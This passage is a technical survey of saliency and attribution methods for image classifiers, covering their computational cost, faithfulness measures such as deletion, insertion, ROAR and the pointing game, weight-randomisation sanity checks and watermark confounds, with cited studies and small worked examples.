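A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of pixels, while methods that hide parts of the image usually take hundreds or thousands of passes. The figures below use the settings from the original papers or from later comparisons.

| Method | Setting | Passes through the network per map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | 1 forward, 1 backward |
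| Grad-CAM | – | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels | 441 forward |
| Optimised mask | 300 iterations | 300 forward and backward |
| LIME | 1,000 or 5,000 samples | 1,000 or 5,000 forward |
| RISE | 4,000 masks for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet50 | 4,000 or 8,000 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | 50 superpixels | about 10¹⁵ forward |

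In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. Filling the hidden parts with realistic content takes far longer. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) reports an average of 70 minutes per picture for the method of Zintgraf and colleagues on VGG-16, even on a graphics processor. Occlusion, LIME and RISE can process their masked pictures in parallel, whereas each step of a mask optimisation depends on the one before. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to predict the optimised mask, which makes a new map almost instant but adds another model whose errors someone has to check.

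Occlusion gives the same map every time for a given square and step size. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE use random samples, so their maps vary from run to run, and halving the random error takes about four times as many samples. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to this noise because it gives distant samples little weight, but they offer no measurements. The argument is also weak for images, because nearly all samples are distant when every mask is equally likely. *GLIME* proposes a more stable variant.

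Petsiuk and colleagues repeated their RISE experiments three times. With VGG-16, the map's highest point lay on the right object in 87.33% of cases on one set of photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points between runs. Their new scores for deleting and inserting pixels varied by 0.0025 or less. However, these are averages over whole datasets, which can stay the same while individual maps change. Petsiuk and colleagues also show several maps with background noise, which they blame partly on using too few masks. A user who depends on one map should therefore rerun the method with new random masks and see which highlights remain.

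## 2015 to 2026: measuring whether a map is faithful

A reader can check a map of the three-pixel linear model by hand because the weights fully describe what the model does, but nobody can do this for a deep network with millions of weights. If someone could, they wouldn't need the map. Labelled photographs don't help either, because a label gives the right class and an outline gives the object's position, but neither shows what the network relied on. Even someone who fully understood the network couldn't identify a single correct map, because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, and contributions depend on the choice of baseline.

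Researchers therefore rely on proxies, most of which remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the prediction suffers.

### Removing pixels in order

Bach and colleagues included a test of this kind, pixel flipping, in their 2015 paper on layer-wise relevance propagation. It changes the pixels with the highest relevance first and records how the output falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it from pixels to small regions. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after the k highest-ranked regions have been replaced, and L is the number of steps, their score is the area over the perturbation curve:

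AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], for k = 0, …, L

A high AOPC means that the output fell early. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats AOPC as a test of whether the map's ordering agrees with the model's behaviour. AOPC depends only on the ordering, so it can't check whether the shares in a map of contributions are the right size. Doubling the top region's score, for example, would leave the AOPC unchanged.

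Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two similar scores along with RISE. Deletion removes pixels in order from highest-ranked to lowest and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

Suppose two maps of the same prediction give these probabilities as the pixels disappear in quarters.

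| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5375 |

Each quarter adds its width, 0.25, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For map A, the total is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.3125. Map A therefore looks more faithful than map B. AOPC gives the same ranking, with 0.56 for map A and 0.38 for map B.

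The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Suppose the picture shows a blackbird against a pale sky, map A highlights the sky, map B highlights the bird, and removed pixels turn black. Map A's order blackens the sky first, which hides the bird's silhouette, so the probability of "blackbird" falls fast. Map B's order blackens the bird first, which leaves the silhouette intact, so the probability falls slowly and map A gets the better score. If removed pixels turn white instead, whitening the sky changes little, while whitening the bird erases it. The two curves could then swap, giving map B the better score of 0.3125, although neither the maps nor the network have changed.

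Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, measured how much the filling matters. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with four fillings: black, white and two kinds of random value. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For pixel flipping, τ between two fillings was sometimes below 0.2, which means that fewer than 60% of the pairs of methods were in the same order. A version that removes whole patches was much more stable, with τ consistently above 0.85.

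### The pointing game

The pointing game checks only the highest point on the map. It counts a hit if that point falls within a human-drawn outline or box around an object of the right class, and the score is the share of hits. The test doesn't require altering pictures or choosing what to fill removed areas with, which is probably one reason it is popular.

However, this test measures whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful. For the classifier that recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and count as a miss, while a misleading map of the hull would count as a hit. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that always points at the centre of the picture would score well on many datasets without using the network at all.

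### Removing pixels and retraining

As with occlusion, the output may fall after a deletion just because the damaged picture looks nothing like the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to rule this out by training a new network on the damaged pictures. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

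1. Make an attribution map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, for example 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with other shares, other attribution methods and a random ranking of the pixels.

The new network has been trained on pictures with missing pixels, so a loss of accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. When the ranking wrongly put the uninformative features first, accuracy after retraining did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

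Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking on photographs. Two variants of SmoothGrad did better, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance.

Later experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, support the same conclusion. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels selected using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that integrated gradients did poorly even though it satisfies completeness.

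These results damaged the reputation of pixel-level maps, but they don't prove that the maps were unfaithful. ROAR tests a new network, which may solve the task differently from the one the map explains. If a map correctly marks the ladder on every fire engine, the retrained network can learn to use the siren instead and remain accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has gone. Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, so a new network can still recognise the object when the removed pixels are scattered dots, but not when they form solid patches.

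ROAR therefore favours smooth maps. In the 2021 paper, Grad-CAM and the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues slightly outscored the paper's own method. Its researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed their maps and repeated the test. The smoothed maps did about as well as the other two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this a persistent blurriness bias and also finds it in ROAD, a related benchmark. Its argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a finished map can't make it more informative about the network, so a score that rises after blurring must be measuring something else too.

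The number of training runs is another obstacle. The 2019 pruning paper compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. Doing this on ImageNet would have taken too much computation. Hooker and colleagues used five repeats.

### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to build images for which part of the correct explanation is known. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. A network answers questions such as what colour the small cube is, and the software that drew the scene records which pixels belong to the cube. The researchers then measure how much of the map's relevance falls on those pixels. FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses cartoonish birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The software can redraw the same bird without its beak, which gives something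 close to x*, the photograph that can't be obtained for a real scene. The fall in the class score then measures the beak's importance without the side effects of covering it with a grey patch.

Both depend on what the network has learned. The correct answer to a question about the cube depends only on the cube, but the network could have learned a shortcut that uses something else in the scene. A faithful map would then highlight that other area and lose points. High accuracy on varied scenes makes such a shortcut less likely.

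Rao and colleagues removed the doubt by changing the network. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) describes the design. The network receives a mosaic of several pictures, each of a different class, and has a separate classification head for each picture. The head that scores "cat" receives information only from the cat's part of the mosaic. The other parts cannot affect its output, whatever it has learned, so any attribution to them is an error.

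One can score a map of a two-by-two mosaic by the share of its positive attribution that falls on the right picture. A map that places 6 units on the cat and 2 on the other three pictures scores 6/8 = 0.75, while a uniform map scores 0.25. The test detects mistakes like the one in the HiResCAM example, where Grad-CAM gave a positive score to a cell whose weight was zero.

Fresz and colleagues give an ordinary network mosaics made of two pictures of the target class and two of other classes. They also count negative attribution, which is correct on the other classes and wrong on the target. They can then score a map with the usual statistics for a classifier, such as precision and sensitivity. But the known answer is only an approximation, because an ordinary network can use the whole mosaic, and something in a picture of a sports car may really have raised the score for "tabby".

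Most of the certainty these tests provide is lost when a method is applied to a real model. In the rewired network, researchers know where the evidence cannot be, but not how it is distributed within the cat's picture, so a map that highlighted only the cat's background could still get a perfect score. Drawn birds have clean edges and few parts, whereas a chest X-ray has faint, overlapping structures and perhaps a hospital's watermark. Failing one of these tests demonstrates a fault in the method, but a method that passes them all might still fail on an X-ray.

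### "Why dog?" and "why dog and not cat?"

All these scores assume that a map is meant to explain why the network predicted this class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that people often have a different question in mind, such as why the network predicted a husky rather than a shih-tzu, or why it predicted a dog at all. Fur might be good evidence for a dog but useless for telling two breeds apart.

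Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.2. One map highlights the muzzle, and removing the muzzle changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.5. Another highlights the fur, and removing the fur changes them to 0.2 and 0.1, with the rest going to other classes. The fur map scores better on deletion because the probability of "dog" falls further. To score maps on the question "why dog and not cat?", Elisha and colleagues average the fall for "dog" and the rise for "cat". The muzzle map gets (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35 and the fur map gets (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so the muzzle map now ranks higher.

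In the actual measure, "dog" and "cat" are groups of classes, and the fall and the rise are averages over each group. The measure for "why dog?" uses only the average fall over the dog classes. One further measure compares two classes, and another compares one class with the rest of its group. Elisha and colleagues compute each measure by blacking out the top 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps of 10 percentage points and taking the area under the curve. They tested five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two vision transformers, adapting the methods to each question where necessary. These are their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

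| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | "Why dog?" | "Why dog and not cat?" | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 46.17 | 36.4 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 42.58 | 32.5 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 41.66 | 31.6 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 33.16 | 26.9 | 5.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.45 | 27.64 | 23.5 | 7.54 |

IIA (iterated integrated attributions) extends integrated gradients to several layers at once, and CDROP is an older contrastive measure. The distinction between the questions is convincing, but there is little evidence in the results that it changes which method to use. On this network, all four new measures rank the five methods in the same order, and deletion gives the same order except that two pairs of adjacent methods are swapped.

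IIA came first on every measure except CDROP, where it came third. Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence that CDROP is flawed and that their own measures are sound. They assume that IIA deserves to win, so this reasoning is close to circular, and three of the four researchers also helped develop IIA. Elisha's team also gives independent objections to CDROP, such as its use of thresholds that work badly on dense maps. They report that the trends held with other fillings, unlike the rankings that Stassin and colleagues got from pixel flipping. Removing a tenth of the picture at a time may be part of the reason.

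### How far the measures agree

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, 2021) shows that a measure called average drop can rank an obviously useless map above real ones. Average drop is the percentage by which the network's confidence falls when the picture is multiplied by the map, so lower scores are better. The paper tests Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map that keeps almost the whole picture. On VGG-16, its average drop was 0.15, against 26.13 for Score-CAM and 66.42 for Grad-CAM.

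Stassin and colleagues ran a broader version of this check. Their dummy maps were random noise, a filter that detects edges, and a fixed blob in the centre, none of which depends on what the network has learned. No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three poorly. On ResNet-50, pixel flipping and its patch-based version both ranked random noise well, perhaps because scattered black dots disrupt a network wherever they fall. Another measure ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* similarly reports that random maps sometimes beat established methods on brain scans and chest X-rays, under a measure that restores the highlighted parts of a blurred picture.

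The measures also rank real methods differently. Stassin and colleagues found that no two measures of faithfulness were significantly correlated on every model and dataset. Pixel flipping and its patch-based version had a τ of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, but the correlation did not hold on ImageNet. With white filling, pixel flipping gave nearly the opposite ranking (τ = −0.67) to a measure that adds pixels in order of importance and checks that the probability keeps rising.

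*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues for a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, compared eleven methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions. The study used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and ten sets of medical images, counted only correct predictions, and averaged each method's ranks over six measures. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the transformer and occlusion on CLIP. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank for ImageNet, 2.67, but dropped to 7.78 for CT scans.

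Insertion and deletion are supposed to measure the same property, but they disagree sharply in the detailed scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion | Rank | Deletion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 1 | 0.165 | 11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 2 | 0.083 | 9 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279 | 7 | 0.038 | 1 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.259 | 8 | 0.049 | 2 |

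Across all eleven methods, insertion and deletion rank 32 of the 55 pairs in opposite orders, which gives a τ of about −0.16. The shape of the maps probably explains this. Insertion suits Grad-CAM because restoring one solid patch quickly brings back a recognisable piece of the object. The path methods are better suited to deletion, since removing scattered pixels damages the whole picture at once. If so, the two scores partly measure how smooth a map is.

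The overall ranks in this benchmark should be treated with caution. Two of the six measures, one for the network's confidence and one for whether its answer is correct, have identical values for every method on ImageNet. The same numbers may have been entered twice, and they count double in the average. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* also gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 in the main text but 4.50 in the supplement, which matches the six listed scores. With 4.50, Grad-CAM comes second on ImageNet, behind guided backpropagation. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 put nearly every test picture in the same class, so the confidence and correctness measures were 0.500 for all eleven methods.

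Averaging ranks would not solve the problem even with clean data. Sensitivity, one of the six measures, is how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. Occlusion got a perfect 0 for ResNet-50, but a map that never changes would also get 0. Kowsar and colleagues found that stability and faithfulness did not go together, so a good average can hide a poor result on the property a user cares about.

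Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from their experiments in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing evaluations don't compare maps fairly or meaningfully, because each evaluation has implicit assumptions. The results above support this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues also criticize the maps for not explaining the network's accuracy or how its classes are related. This criticism is less persuasive, because a map of one prediction isn't meant to explain either.

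Anyone who claims that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to name the measure, filling, model and dataset, because the claim may not hold if any of these changes. Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several fillings. Including a random map in every comparison would also help, because it is one of the few maps for real photographs whose correct rank is known in advance.

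## 2017 to 2026: whether maps depend on the model at all

Removal tests alter the image, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers and compared the attribution maps for the same image before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if a method's map hardly changes, the map can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

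### Randomising the weights

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The cascading test randomised the layer that outputs the class scores first, then worked down towards the pixels. After 17 steps, nothing that Inception v3 had learned was left. The paper also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others trained, with much the same results.

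They measured how similar each new map was to the original in four ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the absolute scores, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated
- the same correlation with the signs kept
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map

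Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM didn't change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods can't help anyone debug a model.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than it sounds, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high, as did those of the two methods that failed. Perhaps two smooth blobs look similar patch by patch even when they come from very different networks.

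After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of a bird, and their absolute scores still had a similar ranking. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The three-pixel linear model shows how both can happen. Suppose random weights of −1, −2 and 3 replace the original ones.

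| Pixel | Value | Original weight | Contribution | Random weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 3 | 0.9 |

Ranked by absolute value, the pixels come in the order 2, 3, 1 both times, largely because pixel 2 is bright. Keeping the signs exactly reverses the order, from 2, 1, 3 to 3, 1, 2. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a picture by random numbers and likewise found that the picture's structure dominated the product. The effect was strongest for sparse pictures such as digits, whose black background stays at zero whatever the weights are.

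Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if one compares signed scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. This is a fair defence of the scores, but it doesn't help a reader who looks at the map and sees a bird. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that people may use maps mainly by looking at them, in which case a good similarity score isn't enough.

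### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also compared normally trained networks with networks trained on shuffled labels. They trained each shuffled-label network until it got more than 95% of its training pictures right, which it could only do by memorising them. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps stay the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, the maps can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

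The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed many signs but kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

Digit images make this a harsh test, though, because their backgrounds are blank. Even a network that memorises random labels can only distinguish the images by their strokes, so a faithful map of that network would highlight the digit too.

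### The edge detector

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, without training or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for the same three photographs, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar. Guided backpropagation and its variants came closest to the edge detector by SSIM. Multiplying a photograph by its edges also produced an image that resembled a typical attribution map. A crisp outline of a bird is therefore not evidence that the classifier used the bird's shape, or that a classifier was involved at all.

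Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the convolution itself, using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum. A single row of pixels is enough to see how it works. Let the filter's response at pixel i be

r_i = −x_{i−1} + 2x_{i+1}

and let the score be the sum of ReLU(r_i) over the row. The weights −1 and 2 are arbitrary. For a row that changes from bright to dark in the middle and continues unchanged at both ends, the gradients are as follows.

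| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pixel enters two responses, one with weight −1 and one with weight 2. In a uniform area both responses are positive, so the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1 regardless of the brightness. The response computed from pixels 4 and 5 is −1 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.6, and the ReLU blocks it. Those pixels each lose one of their two terms, so the gradient changes only around the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they don't prove it.

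### What guided backpropagation recovers

Guided backpropagation's failure fits the earlier finding that it partly reconstructs the picture. Nie and colleagues also tested VGG-16 with its trained convolutional layers kept and the fully connected layers above them randomised. The guided map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. The convolutional layers determine which patches of the picture appear in the map, and the layers that combine those patches into class scores hardly affect it.

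They found a likely reason in the first fully connected layer. The incoming weights of the two neurons they examined had nearly the same distribution, so the guided rule should give nearly the same map for either neuron. Adding identical maps with only positive weights gives the same map again, so it makes little difference which class the backward pass starts from.

However, the convolutional weights do affect the result. Guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, including the background, when VGG-16 was fully random, but kept only the patches the filters responded to when the network was trained. Adebayo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call such methods independent of the model. A guided map shows something about what the filters respond to, but very little about the decision.

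The reconstruction also depends on the filters being small. A network without convolutions reconstructed a 64-by-64-pixel picture less well, even with 70,000 hidden neurons, than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked like a panda, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably. The guided and deconvolutional maps barely changed, so they could have been used equally well to "explain" either answer.

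### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the content of the test images confounds the comparison between maps of trained and untrained networks. A typical ImageNet photograph shows one object near the centre, and an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map of the trained network should highlight the object. An untrained network may also respond to it because there is little else in the picture, so the two maps could agree even if the method were perfect.

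Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where only part of the picture determines the label. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. For the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map looked like the map from a network with random weights.

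Yona and Greenfeld also paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. After training on such pairs, a network with 77% accuracy had maps that highlighted only the espresso. The maps of an untrained network, and of one trained on ordinary ImageNet, highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason from these tests to prefer one over the other.

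Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without similarity scores, but these show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' results, since a network trained to ignore baboons may well learn filters that no longer pass on baboon features. It doesn't address the criticism that guided maps are the same for every class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different classes.

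Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, the factor is 1 for identical maps and 0 for unrelated ones. A "method" that ignores the network and outputs fresh random noise each time would therefore get the best possible score. Raw gradients resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect the noise rather than their dependence on the weights.

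They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes survive randomisation. In one experiment, they kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised everything above layer 12. LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, and left the lake and grass blank. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, no layer above them can, whether trained or random.

Strong responses also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose two groups of neurons of equal size connect to the next layer through random weights, and the values in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. The parts of the picture that cause the strongest responses therefore usually dominate the map both before and after randomisation.

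Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The network's behaviour had changed only partly, so its maps shouldn't have changed completely.

These are good reasons not to read much into small differences between methods. They are less convincing at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer remains to justify the similarity.

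Binder and colleagues were prompted by a conflict between randomisation tests and blurring tests. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each picture and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, despite producing maps that had changed less under randomisation. The conflict doesn't settle which test is right, because Binder and colleagues admit that the blurring test is imperfect too, and most of them helped create LRP.

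They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test, which seems right. A pass shows that the map responds to the weights, but not that it responds correctly. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass every version of the test.

According to Chaszczewicz, a failure shows that, for the method and task tested, the network's structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It doesn't show that the method ignores the weights in general. Someone who wants to debug that network on that task still has a good reason to choose another method.

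### Shifted inputs and altered maps

Maps can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data, a common step in preparing images for a network. If the constants inside the network compensate for the shift, every prediction stays the same. The researchers argue that the attribution map should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance, and they found that numerous methods violated it.

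In the three-pixel model, adding 1 to each pixel value gives 1.1, 1.9 and 1.3. The weights add up to 3, so lowering the constant from 0.5 to −2.5 keeps the score at 1.2 and leaves the gradient unchanged. But weight times value now gives 4.4, 1.9 and −2.6, instead of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.6. Pixel 1 has replaced pixel 2 as the largest contributor, although the picture and the prediction are unchanged.

Integrated gradients gives the same new numbers if the baseline stays at zero, because black is now encoded as 1. Moving the baseline to 1 restores the original shares, so the error comes from the baseline rather than the integration. This mistake is easy to make, for example when software uses a baseline of zero by default and an earlier step has shifted the data.

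Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that imperceptible changes to a picture can drastically alter its map while the prediction stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by treating the class score as the height of a surface above all possible pictures. The prediction depends on the height, and the gradient depends on the slope. Where the surface is sharply curved, two neighbouring pictures can have almost the same height but very different slopes.

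Their remedy is to reduce the curvature. When they compute the map, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

which bends gradually instead of having a corner. A smaller β gives a gentler bend and a more stable map. SmoothGrad has a similar effect, and both maps describe a smoothed version of the network rather than the original.

### Two classes, one map

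A map for "terrier" that looks the same as the map for "sofa" can't show why the network chose "terrier". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and its relatives for this problem. They sampled 1,000 pictures for each network and dataset, kept those the network classified correctly, and made one map for the most probable class and another for the runner-up. They compared the top 5% of pixels in the two maps. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

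These are the results for networks trained on ImageNet. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score falls without it.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
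| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but failed this one on three of the four networks. On DenseNet, which methods passed depended on the layer that supplied the feature maps. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the final pooling, where nearly all were active, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

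CASE is their own method. It takes the gradient γ of the class score with respect to the feature maps, and the average gradient γ̄ for the three classes with which the network most often confuses this one. It then removes the part of γ that points in the same direction as γ̄:

γ⊥ = γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) · γ̄

For two features with γ = (3, 1) and γ̄ = (2, 0), the result is (0, 1). The first feature also supports the confused classes, so its value becomes zero and only the second contributes to the map.

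CASE was built to remove what similar classes share, so its lower overlap on this test is not surprising, but its maps were not more faithful. When Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels, ResNet's confidence fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, which is not a significant difference. On VGG, confidence fell by 0.132 with CASE, a significantly worse result than the drops of 0.147 with Score-CAM and 0.154 with LayerCAM.

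High overlap can be legitimate. The second-highest-scoring class on ImageNet is often similar to the top one, such as another breed of terrier, and the network may use the same face as evidence for both. The 50% threshold can't distinguish this case from a method that ignores the class. Random noise would also pass easily, with an expected overlap of 5%. The test would be more informative if it included only pairs of unrelated classes that are both visible in the picture.

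### Watermarks that carry no information

An LRP map once highlighted a photographer's watermark in a horse picture, which turned out to be more common in one class than the other. Researchers have since cited this as proof that maps reveal what a network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway because it stands out.

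They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so the watermark didn't help predict the class. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starts per split.

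The confounded networks did use the watermark. Their AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.92 on confounded test pictures but 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average absolute score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of the network's training data. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained for the confounded and balanced networks. Gradient SHAP is a version of SHAP that averages gradients over random baselines.

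| Method | Watermark present or absent in the test picture | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 67% | 3% |

Across all combinations of training data, the presence of the watermark explained between 42% and 72% of the variation. Confounded training raised the ratio slightly but consistently, so the maps depended somewhat on what the networks had learned. But the difference was too small to tell from a single map whether a network relied on the watermark. An edge filter with no access to any network also gave the watermark a higher score, and the watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation in that case.

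The watermark's novelty affected its scores more than the information it carried. Its scores were highest in the networks trained without watermarks, and the difference between these and the balanced networks explained 10% to 33% of the variation.

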